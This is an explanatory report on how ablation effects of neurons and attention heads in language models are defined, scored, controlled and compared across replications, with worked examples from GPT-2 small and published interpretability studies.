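# Reproducibility of ablation effects for neurons and attention heads in language models

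## What ablation studies measure and what it means to reproduce one

In an ablation study of a language model, researchers switch off one part of the model and measure how the output changes. This is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by its internal computations. In this report, the part is a single neuron or a single attention head, and "unit" refers to either. If the model gets much worse at a task without a unit, researchers usually conclude that the unit contributes to that task.

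How much ablating a unit worsens a model's performance depends partly on the experimenter's choices: the texts, the positions in them at which to intervene, the value that replaces the unit's activity, and the score. Each choice can change the result, so two papers can report different effects for the same attention head without either being wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists reproducibility among the field's weak points. According to the survey, many techniques have many free settings, results vary with factors that look irrelevant, and authors often underreport whether a finding survives repetition.

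### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and its position is its place in the text. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer in terms of a residual stream, a vector (list of numbers) at each position that starts as a representation of the token there. Each layer in turn computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

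A layer has two blocks. In the attention block, several attention heads run in parallel. For a given position, a head calculates a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how a model finishes incomplete sentences about two people. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last word, "to", which can contain information about Mary only if a head has moved it there.

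The other block is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applying a simple non-linear function. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream. If n₁ is the activation of neuron 1 and w₁ its vector, the whole block adds n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … to the stream. Removing a neuron therefore means overwriting one number per position, instead of a vector per position as for a head.

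After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is higher by d, that token is e^d times as probable as the other.

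Each unit adds its output to the residual stream, so one can calculate its direct effect on a token's logit without removing it. Ablating the unit also changes the input to later layers, so the resulting change in the model's output combines this direct effect with the unit's effects through other units and any compensation by them.

### One ablation, step by step

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to researcher Neel Nanda's TransformerLens software library, contains a complete ablation of one of these 144 heads. The input is a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper, 33 positions long.

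The code first runs the intact model and records the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the positions in the sentence. The intact model has a loss of 3.999, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1.8% for the right token.

The code then runs the model on the same sentence again without head 8 in layer 0 (heads and layers are both numbered from zero). A short function intercepts the vectors that head 8 is about to sum and sets them to zero at all 33 positions. Their weighted sum is therefore zero, and the head adds nothing to the stream. The other eleven heads in the layer work as before, and every later layer recalculates from the changed stream. The loss rises by 1.454 to 5.453, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.4%.

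Even this experiment has a reproducibility problem. Another published copy of the TransformerLens notebook has the same ablation code and the same intact loss of 3.999, but its ablated loss is 4.117. That is a rise of 0.118, about a twelfth of the rise in the first copy. One copy ran on a CPU and the other on a GPU, and they appear to use different releases of the library. Rounding differences between processors are normally far smaller, so a software change seems the likelier cause, though neither copy contains an explanation. The prose in both copies also describes an ablation of head 7, but the code ablates head 8, so someone who reimplemented the experiment from the prose would test a different head.

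### The effect and the inputs that define it

For a unit u and an input x, let M(x) be the score of the intact model and M(x; u ← r) the score after the experimenter has replaced the unit's activation with r. The ablation effect is

effect(u, x) = M(x) − M(x; u ← r)

If a higher score is better, a positive effect means that the unit was helping on that input. Lower loss is better, so with loss a negative effect means the unit was helping, as with the −1.454 that the formula gives for the notebook's head. Authors who use loss often reverse the subtraction and report the increase in loss.

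A paper's headline number is usually the average of this quantity over some set of inputs D:

effect(u, D) = average of effect(u, x) over all x in D

Barez and colleagues define the effect in this form and use a set of prompts to represent the behaviour. The meaning of the number therefore depends on D, just as the meaning of an average height depends on the population measured. Suppose that removing a neuron lowers the score by 2 points on one text in fifty and has no effect on the others. The average drop is 0.04 points over all the texts and 2 points over the texts where the neuron matters, and both figures are correct. Such a case is plausible because single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, and a set of inputs may contain many examples of one concept and none of another.

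In the Mary and John task, results can depend heavily on D even before anything is ablated. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and mainly scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. When they inserted an extra sentence that repeated the right name, the mean fell to 1.23. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a preprint that uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Different sentences could explain the gap from 99.3%, and so could a stricter definition of a right answer, such as requiring the name to be the model's top guess among all tokens. Either would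 also change the baseline for an ablation.

### What goes in place of the unit

The replacement r belongs to the definition too. Four choices matter here:

- Zero: the unit's activation becomes 0.
- Mean: the activation becomes the unit's average over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample: the activation becomes the one the unit had on a different input.
- Optimal: the activation becomes a constant that keeps the ablated model's average loss as low as possible.

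*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists zero, mean and resample ablation as common practice, along with adding random noise. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces the optimised constant. These methods can produce different effects for the same unit because they remove different amounts of information and disturb the later layers to different degrees.

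Mean ablation requires a second set of inputs to compute the average, and someone who repeats an experiment with a different set is running a different ablation. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same templates as the task but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Averaging over the original task sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the answer. They also averaged within each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

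### What a lesion can show

The reasoning behind ablation comes from neuroscience. In a lesion study, researchers look at what a person or an animal can no longer do after damage to a region of the brain, and infer that the region helps produce any lost ability. Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as the neural network counterpart of a lesion study. Unlike a researcher studying stroke patients, an experimenter can run the same network on the same sentence with and without a unit, change nothing else, and restore the unit afterwards.

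A well-run ablation shows only that the model's score depended on the unit for the inputs and replacement tested. Even this narrow claim needs a control, since removing almost any part of a network may do some damage. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the loss of performance with the effect of ablating random components of matched size.

An ablation does not show what the unit computes. Geiger and colleagues write that an ablation study is meant to determine whether a model uses a concept, and leaves open how the model uses it. A claim about function requires more evidence. In the Mary and John task, for example, Wang and colleagues identified three heads that directly raised the logit of the right name. Before calling them Name Mover Heads, they made two checks that did not involve ablation. They measured where the heads attend, and found that on average 0.59 of the attention weight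 fell on the right name. They also tested whether the heads copy names in general, by multiplying the representation of a name by each head's weight matrices, as if the head had attended to that name alone, and looking at which tokens ranked highest. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ablating heads that do nothing would look the same. A near-zero effect therefore supports the claim that the model can do the task without the unit, but the unit may still play a part when it is left intact.

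### Four meanings of reproduction

Researchers who say that an ablation result "reproduces" may have any of four checks in mind.

The most literal reproduction is to rerun the same code on the same model and the same inputs. This should give the same number up to rounding. If it doesn't, something is wrong or undocumented, such as a software version, a random seed, or a head that has one index in the text and another in the code. The two TransformerLens notebooks fail this test. Passing it is not evidence that the authors interpreted the effect correctly.

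A reproduction can also keep the model, the unit and the ablation method the same and change the inputs. The new inputs may be the same templates with new names, which test little beyond sampling error, or they may be paraphrases, longer texts or texts on another subject. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much a unit's effect varies across paraphrases of each prompt. Large variation would be a warning, since a paraphrase is meant to leave the task unchanged. Variation between domains need not be, because a neuron that matters for French text but not for English may have a stable effect in each language.

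Changing only the replacement value tests whether the conclusion depends on how the experimenter removed the unit. Zero ablation gave Wang and colleagues noisy results. They thought later parts of the model might rely on a unit's average activation as a constant, so they replaced activations with their mean instead. If an effect is large under zero ablation and vanishes under mean ablation, the model may have needed the unit's average activation without using its variation from one input to the next.

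Finally, one can look for the same effect in another model, or in a second training run of the same architecture. It is then less clear which units correspond. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no particular reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to do the same job in two different runs. Researchers have to match units by what they do, or make a claim about a class of units, such as that a few late heads account for most of the effect. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, and again found that only a small number of heads directly influenced the output. Not all of those heads attended to the two names, however, so the specific mechanism did not fully carry over.

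A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. An effect may match to three decimals every time someone runs the code but disappear on new sentences, because the original researchers picked the sentences on which it was largest. It may hold across a hundred paraphrases under zero ablation but shrink under every other replacement. A software update can also change the exact figure while the ranking of heads stays the same in every model tested. A failed rerun counts against the original number, but a different effect on new inputs or under a new replacement does not by itself, because by the definition above it is a measurement of a different quantity. It counts against the original researchers only to the extent that they claimed something more general than they measured. They often have, since few people are interested in a head's effect on 15 sentence templates for its own sake.

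## How ablation effects are scored and summarised

The formula for an ablation effect, M(x) − M(x; u ← r), works with any score M computed from the model's output. Most studies use accuracy, log-probability, loss, logit difference or KL divergence. Researchers then often rescale the effect, for example as a percentage of the intact score, and average it over the inputs.

### The common scores

In the formulas below, z_t is the logit of token t and p_t is its probability. The correct token is y, and w is a wrong token the experimenter picked for comparison. Logarithms are natural, so log-probabilities and KL divergences are in nats.

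- Accuracy: the share of inputs on which y has the highest logit of all tokens.
- Log-probability of the correct answer: log p_y = z_y − log Σ_t e^(z_t).
- Loss: −log p of the token that came next, averaged over positions.
- Logit difference: z_y − z_w.
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: Σ_t p_t log(p_t / q_t), where p_t is the intact model's probability for token t and q_t the ablated model's.

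KL divergence already compares the original and ablated models, so it measures the ablation effect without any subtraction. For answers of several tokens, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) sums the tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the correct earlier tokens.

These scores can conflict even for a very simple unit. Suppose a model's vocabulary has only two tokens, y and w, and one head adds exactly 2 to the logit difference on every input. The table shows the effect of ablating that head on three inputs, one where the intact model is confidently right, one where it is narrowly right, and one where it is wrong.

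| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference, intact → ablated | 5 → 3 | 1 → −1 | −3 → −5 |
| Fall in logit difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in log-probability (nats) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Fall in probability (percentage points) | 4 | 46 | 4 |
| Answer, intact → ablated | right → right | right → wrong | wrong → wrong |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

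The head does the same thing on all three inputs, but only the logit difference falls by the same amount each time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point about probability in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. When scores disagree, they trust logit difference the most. The logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a fixed contribution by a head changes the logits by a roughly fixed amount.

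### Floor and ceiling effects

Accuracy changes only when the model's top-ranked token changes. On input C the model was already wrong, so ablation could not lower its accuracy. This is a floor effect. On input A the right answer was so far ahead that it stayed on top after losing 2 logits, which is a ceiling effect. Unlike a floor, a ceiling can be overcome, because a large enough ablation will still change some answers. Both effects occur in real experiments. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's arithmetic task and 99.5% on a copying task, but its log-probability could still fall on both.

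Accuracy can also mislead when it is nowhere near 0% or 100%, because many components usually contribute to an answer. If ablating any one of them leaves the right token narrowly ahead, they all look unimportant. If the margin is a little smaller, one component may look decisive because ablating it changes the answer, although others contribute almost as much. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous scores for exploring which components matter. They consider accuracy reasonable for the final test of a whole circuit, since whether the model answers correctly is often what one wants to know.

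### What the continuous scores leave out

Log-probability has no lower bound, but once the model is nearly certain of the right answer, a further gain or loss of confidence barely changes it. It also depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary, so in the Mary and John task it does not distinguish a head that promotes names in general from one that promotes only the right name.

Loss is log-probability with the sign reversed, so it has the same properties. Averaging it over ordinary text can also hide a large effect at a few positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents per-token losses with one head removed at a time, which keeps such positions visible.

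Logit difference cancels out anything that raises y and w equally, so a head that promotes all names equally has no effect on it. However, it leaves out every other token, so a model that prefers "Mary" to "John" may still predict "the". The score can also change because of w alone, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers separately as well. They also warn that indiscriminate damage tends to push a model towards equal probabilities for all tokens. On an input where the model wrongly favours w, such damage raises the logit difference and looks like an improvement.

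KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and is never negative, so an ablation that improves the model's answer gets a positive score, just like one that worsens it. This is useful for finding heads that work against the right answer, but KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the task. Researchers with many units to test often estimate each ablation's effect from the slope of the score at the intact model, without running the ablation. This method fails for KL divergence, which is at its minimum, zero, when the intact and ablated models are identical, and so has a slope of zero there. As *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out, the estimate is therefore exactly zero whatever the true effect.

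### Cases in which the choice of score mattered

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison of scores in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They used activation patching, which is roughly an ablation in reverse. The experimenter changes the input sentence so that the model no longer gives the original answer, then copies in one component's activation from the original sentence and measures how far this restores the original answer.

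In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer.head), that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. When they altered the sentence by swapping one name, logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed 11.10. The alteration had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than the 0.027 fall needed for detection. This is another floor effect, this time in a continuous score. When the altered sentence had three unrelated names, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and probability missed both heads while logit difference still detected them.

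The choice of score also affected which tokens seemed most important. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted them by substituting another subject, and restored MLP outputs at each token of the subject's name. The total effect at the name's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference, called KL divergence reasonable, and advised against probability.

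In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adds two numbers between 0 and 99. To find out how many neurons the model needs, they ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. About 1% of the neurons were enough for 80% accuracy. But ablating some neurons raised the score they call logit difference while lowering accuracy.

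They hypothesise that these ablations boost the answer token a lot on some prompts and not at all on others. They did not test this, and chose their neurons by accuracy instead. Uneven boosts would explain why the average rose without any gain in right answers. Such boosts would not by themselves explain why accuracy fell, since an answer token that gains or stays level loses its lead only if another token gains more.

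Kantamneni and Tegmark define their score in a way that makes such a conflict with accuracy more likely. Their "logit difference" is the change in the correct answer's logit between two runs, and involves no wrong answer. Suppose an ablation raises the correct answer's logit from 10 to 12 and a wrong answer's logit from 9 to 13. Their score goes up by 2, but the model now answers wrongly. The usual logit difference, which subtracts the wrong answer's logit from the correct answer's, would have gone from +1 to −1, in agreement with accuracy. They did not investigate further, so it is unclear how much of the conflict comes from uneven boosts and how much from increases in wrong answers' logits. Readers who compare logit differences from two papers need to check that both papers subtract the same quantities.

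### Effects as a share of the intact score

It is hard to tell whether a fall of 0.5 in logit difference is large without something to compare it with. A common solution is to divide by the intact model's score:

relative effect(u, x) = effect(u, x) / M(x)

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses fractional logit difference decrease to score interventions on the Mary and John task. The score is 0 if the intervention changes nothing, 1 if the model no longer prefers either name, and above 1 if the preference reverses. Zhang and Nanda instead divide by the gap in logit difference between the original and altered sentences to keep values between 0 and 1, and *A Implies B* (2024) uses a calibrated logit difference for a similar purpose.

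When an ablation effect is divided by the baseline score, the result depends on the baseline as much as on the unit. A fall of 0.5 would be 14% of Wang and colleagues' average of 3.56 on their standard sentences, but 41% of the 1.23 that they measured with the extra sentence. The division also needs a score with a meaningful zero. Logit difference has one, because it is zero when the model gives the two answers equal probability. Log-probability is zero when the right answer has a probability of 1, so the share that a given fall represents grows without limit as the model gets better.

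Dividing the effect by the score M(x) separately for each input is risky when M(x) is close to zero, because a few inputs then dominate the average. Dividing the average effect by the average score avoids this but gives a different quantity. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) gives a rough idea of the difference using another ratio, an ablation's effect a few tokens later divided by its immediate effect. Working observation by observation gave values between 0.97 and 1.35 times those from summarising each unit first. The units were SAE latents, which are directions in activation space that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns as an alternative to neurons.

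### Matched controls

Another way to judge an ablation effect is to compare it with the effects of ablating other units of the same kind. To do this for a set of heads in GPT-2 small, Huang measured the fall in log-probability from ablating each of the 144 heads on half of the copying examples, and picked the five heads with the largest effects. Huang then measured those five again on the other half, which was used for nothing else. The second measurement is needed because the top of any noisy ranking is partly luck, which does not carry over to new examples.

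Huang then compared the five heads with two control groups. For the random-head control, a program drew five heads from the 144, and repeated this 1,000 times. For the layer-matched control, it replaced each chosen head with a head from the same layer that was not among the five. The mean effect on the held-out data was 0.412 nats for the chosen heads, 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads. None of the 1,000 draws in either group reached 0.412. If k of B draws have an effect at least as large as that of the chosen heads, the usual estimate of the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), which here is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

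Such a result shows that the heads matter more than arbitrary heads, but they might matter for every task. Huang therefore also subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The chosen heads had a difference of 0.139 nats, and 7.8% of random draws matched or exceeded this by the same estimate. In a larger rerun, that share rose to 27.4%. The heads passed both controls for size, but there was little evidence that they were specific to copying.

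Matching controls by layer matters most where a whole layer is sensitive. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a preprint on the model Gemma 4 31B, reports a head whose ablation lowered performance on a reinforcement-learning task by 53.3 percentage points, over three times the 16.7-point drop for the head chosen as a negative control. But ablating a head in the same layer caused an average drop of 25.9 points, and three of the layer's 32 heads caused a drop larger than 53.3 points. A randomly chosen head from the layer would therefore do at least as much damage one time in eight. With only one control head, the comparison depends heavily on which head is chosen.

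The number of draws matters for the same reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares each set of ablated heads with five random sets of the same size, drawn from heads that were not selected. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues ablated more and more heads, ordered by a measure of how they combine information, and compared the KL divergence with that from five runs in random order. With five draws, the formula above cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Huang could use 1,000 draws because each one only averages single-head effects that were already measured, whereas ablating several heads together requires a new run of the model for every set. The heads that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed first are also mostly in the middle layers, while their random order draws on all layers, so some of the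 extra damage might come from which layers the heads are in.

### Effects relative to the size of the perturbation

When an experimenter overwrites a unit's output, the residual stream changes by a vector Δ, the replacement minus the original. A longer Δ usually does more damage, so some researchers divide the effect by its length, ‖Δ‖. The result measures how sensitive the model is to a change of a given size at that point, rather than how much the model relies on the unit, since a unit with a tiny output can have a large effect relative to ‖Δ‖. For SAE latents, Noël found that this rescaling can reverse the outcome of a comparison. Its effect also depends on the score. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of ‖Δ‖, so dividing by ‖Δ‖ does not remove the dependence on size.

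One can instead compare the ablation with a random perturbation of equal length. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for an image classifier, MambaVision, that combines attention blocks with blocks of a recurrent type called Mamba. They removed whole blocks, not single heads or neurons. Mean ablation of a block adds Δ to the stream. Their control, or null, adds the same numbers with the coordinates shuffled, so that the push has the same length and enters at the same place but has lost its relation to what the block computed. The content effect of a block is

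C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation

A positive C means that the real ablation did more damage than a meaningless push of the same size.

In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average over 50,000 images, and the shuffled push lowered it by nearly as much. The average C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The test can detect content when it is present. In DeiT-Small, a standard image transformer, removing a layer's attention lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its null did.

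Part of that contrast arises because MambaVision's blocks do so little damage in the first place. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share,

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

where the sums run over blocks, d is the damage from the real ablation of a block, and v is the sampling variance of its C. R is 0 if the nulls reproduce all the damage and 1 if content effects are as large as the damage. It was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.91 for DeiT-Small, and 0.24 for Swin-T, another transformer for images. By this measure MambaVision no longer stands out.

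Two practical points from the same study apply to random perturbations in general. First, a single shuffle can mislead. For one block of Swin-T, C was +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten. Second, the result can depend on the score. One MambaVision block did worse than its null by accuracy but better by log-probability. Kousar and Zia then checked the rank of the right class among all 1,000 classes. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes log-probability but not rank. By rank, the block and its null were almost equal. They concluded that the differences in log-probability were shifts in the model's confidence that did not change the order of the classes.

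None of these figures applies to language models, but the method could. A single neuron always changes the residual stream along the same line, so the control would be a change of equal size in some other direction.

### Averages over inputs

Suppose a researcher ablates a neuron on ten inputs. The log-probability of the right answer falls by 0.01 nats on nine of them and by 1.5 nats on the tenth.

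- The mean effect is (9 × 0.01 + 1.5)/10 = 0.159 nats, which corresponds to a fall of about 15% in the answer's probability. A reader would conclude that the neuron is moderately important across the board, although no input has an effect anywhere near this size.
- The median is 0.01 nats, a fall of about 1%. A reader would conclude that the neuron hardly matters.
- The maximum is 1.5 nats, a fall of 78%. A reader would conclude that the neuron is crucial.

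A reader who had the mean and the median together would at least know that a few inputs account for most of the effect.

The mean is also hard to reproduce in a case like this. Suppose one input in ten has the large effect in the wider population too. A new random sample of ten inputs has a 35% chance of containing none of them, which gives a mean of 0.01, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives a mean of at least 0.308. A sound replication could easily find an effect one sixteenth the size of the original, or twice as large. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of inputs, so a study with 1,000 inputs will normally report a higher maximum than a study with ten.

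Large effects can also cancel when they are averaged. If a head raises the logit difference by 0.4 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, the average of the signed effects is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 0.4. The signed average measures how much the model's average performance would change without the head, while the absolute average measures how much individual outputs would change.

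Positive and negative effects also cancel in averages over units. In Swin-T, Kousar and Zia found significant content effects in eight of the twelve blocks, but six were positive and two negative, and the average was only +0.07 points. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but it also stops random errors from cancelling, so even a unit that does nothing will have a positive average if the measurements are noisy. This is why the formula for R subtracts v from each squared effect. KL divergence behaves like an absolute value here because it is never negative on any input.

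### Agreement between two sets of results

Two studies that ablate the same set of units produce two lists of effects. The most common measure of their agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. One ranks the units by effect in each list, takes the difference d between each unit's two ranks, and, if there are no ties, calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

for n units. It is 1 if the order is identical, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Between the two halves of the copying data, Huang found a ρ of 0.974 over all 144 heads.

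Most papers discuss only the few units at the top of the list. A direct check is to measure the overlap between the top k units in each list, either as a count or as the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two top-five lists share three units, the Jaccard index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

A high ρ does not guarantee any overlap among the top-ranked units. For example, two studies of twenty units might agree on the order of the bottom ten, while the units ranked 1 to 5 in the first study are ranked 6 to 10 in the second, and vice versa. If each of those ten units moves exactly five places, Σ d² = 250 and ρ = 0.81, but the two top fives have no unit in common. With 144 heads and the same swap, ρ would be 0.9995. Conversely, if two studies of 144 heads agree exactly on the top five but rank the other 139 in unrelated orders, ρ will be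 about 0.1. Neither measure depends on scale, so both would be perfect even if every effect in one study were ten times as large as in the other.

When there are more than two sets of results, one can use the generalizability coefficient, a measure from psychological testing. It applies when researchers have measured the same units under several conditions, such as different prompt sets. They split the variation in the results into three parts: v_u, the variance between units; v_uc, the variance that arises because some units have larger effects under some conditions than under others; and v_e, the remaining error. If they average over n conditions with one measurement in each, the coefficient is

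G = v_u / (v_u + v_uc/n + v_e/n)

G is the share of the variance in the averaged results that comes from stable differences between units. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes it as the proportion of the observed variance that a fresh draw of conditions would reproduce, and notes that one can solve the formula for the number of conditions needed to reach a given reliability. For example, with v_u = 6, v_uc = 2 and v_e = 2, G is 0.60 for one condition and 0.86 for four, and reaching 0.90 takes six. If the conditions vary in more than one way, each source of variation gets its own term. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, gives such a formula for prompts, repeated runs and models.

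Averaging over prompts can make a measurement considerably more reliable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports on 15 models that answered 2,365 multiple-choice questions under 32 versions of the prompt. The reliability of a question's measured difficulty was at most 0.65 with a single version, but averaging all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. These results concern question difficulty rather than ablation effects, but a ranking of heads from a single prompt template is also a measurement under only one condition.

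Noël applies the coefficient to ablation, with SAE latents as the units and six separately trained autoencoders as the conditions. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.738 when each autoencoder determined which tokens were measured and 0.869 when all six used the same tokens. Unlike the formula above, Noël's does not divide v_uc by n. With the invented variances, it would give 0.71 instead of 0.86 for four conditions, and it could not exceed 0.75 with any number of conditions. Coefficients from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same formula. The papers must also cover a similar range of units, because including a few heads with very large effects raises v_u, and with it G, even if the order of all the other heads remains just as unstable.

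## Studies that average over task data or ordinary text

In the most common kind of ablation study, researchers remove one unit, measure the change in the model's average score on a whole test set, and restore the unit before removing the next. To find out how many units a model can do without, they rank the units by some measure of importance and remove more and more of them from the top or bottom of the ranking. Both methods produce a single number for each unit or set of units. For a single unit, the number is usually small, and researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from that.

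### One attention head at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from two transformers. One was an English-to-French translation model whose encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 6 layers of 16 heads. They set the output of each of these 96 heads to zero, one at a time, and used the model to translate a test set of news text. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05.

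Only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to the score when removed (p < 0.01), and removing 4 of those 8 raised it. The largest fall was 0.53 points and the largest rise 0.24. If no head had any effect, about one of 96 tests would pass this threshold by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real. They are small, at most 1.5% of the intact model's score.

Michel and colleagues published all 96 changes in BLEU from removing individual encoder heads. BLEU rose in 71 cases, and the mean change was a rise of about 0.03 points. The mean absolute change was about 0.08 points. The mean change can mislead about individual heads, since the two most harmful removals lowered BLEU by 0.53 and 0.33 points.

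Whether a change is statistically significant depends on more than its size. Removing head 11 of layer 2 raised BLEU by 0.15, which was significant, but removing either of two heads in layer 6 raised it by the same amount and was not. The test repeatedly resamples the sentences, so a change that recurs across many of them is more likely to be significant than an equal net change made up of larger gains and losses.

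The other model was BERT, which Michel and colleagues had trained further to judge how one sentence relates in meaning to another. Again, most of its 144 heads could be removed without much change in accuracy. They concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model.

Michel and colleagues knew that their single-head ablation results might hold only for their test sets, so they repeated the ablations on a second set for each task. For translation, they used noisy text that was very different from news, and for BERT, they used sentence pairs from other domains. In both cases, the heads' effects on the two sets correlated above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have the same effect on the other. They called these heads "universally" important.

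That reading is generous, because a correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one set account for a quarter of the variance in the effects on the other. Measurement noise lowers the correlation, so the true agreement may be better. But when most effects are close to zero, a few heads with large effects can produce such a correlation alone, even if the order of the rest is arbitrary. The translation effects also varied much more on the noisy text than on the news. The result supports a claim about the few most important heads in each model, but it gives little reason to expect the other heads to keep their rank, or any head to keep the same effect size.

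Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that, it fell sharply. Almost any single head can be removed with little harm, partly because the remaining heads can compensate, but most heads cannot be removed together. Some layers are also more sensitive to removal than others. The translation model lost 13.56 BLEU points when only the best head remained in the last layer of heads that connect the French output to the English input.

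To rank heads for pruning, they calculated how steeply the loss changes on each input as a head is turned down, took the absolute value, and averaged over inputs. They found the absolute value crucial because it keeps slopes of opposite sign on different inputs from cancelling. This ranking worked better for pruning than one based on the measured effect of removing each head. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of absolute values, because their ranking also uses slopes instead of actual ablations, but it does show that a head's average effect was not the best available guide to which heads the model could do without.

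In the same year, Voita and colleagues similarly concluded in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that specialised heads contribute most in translation models and the rest can be pruned. They pruned heads while training continued, so the model could adapt, and their results are not directly comparable with the effect of removing a head from a finished model.

### Neurons in ranked order

A model has far more neurons than heads, and early studies mostly removed neurons in groups. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied translation models built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the LSTM's hidden state, not of a transformer's MLP layers.

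To find the important neurons, the researchers trained three models on different parts of the data. They then ranked each neuron in one model by its highest correlation with any neuron in another, reasoning that independently trained models would share whatever the task requires. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 points for the bottom 50.

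The contrast is large enough to show that the ranking carries information. But the bottom-ranked neurons are not a neutral control, since they may be unusually unimportant, and the comparison doesn't show how much damage ablating 50 arbitrary neurons would do. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by the variance of their activation and by its distance from the mean. Ablating the top neurons in these rankings did less damage, and their top 50 shared less than 10% of their neurons with the original top 50. Two plausible measures of importance can therefore pick out almost entirely different neurons in the same model.

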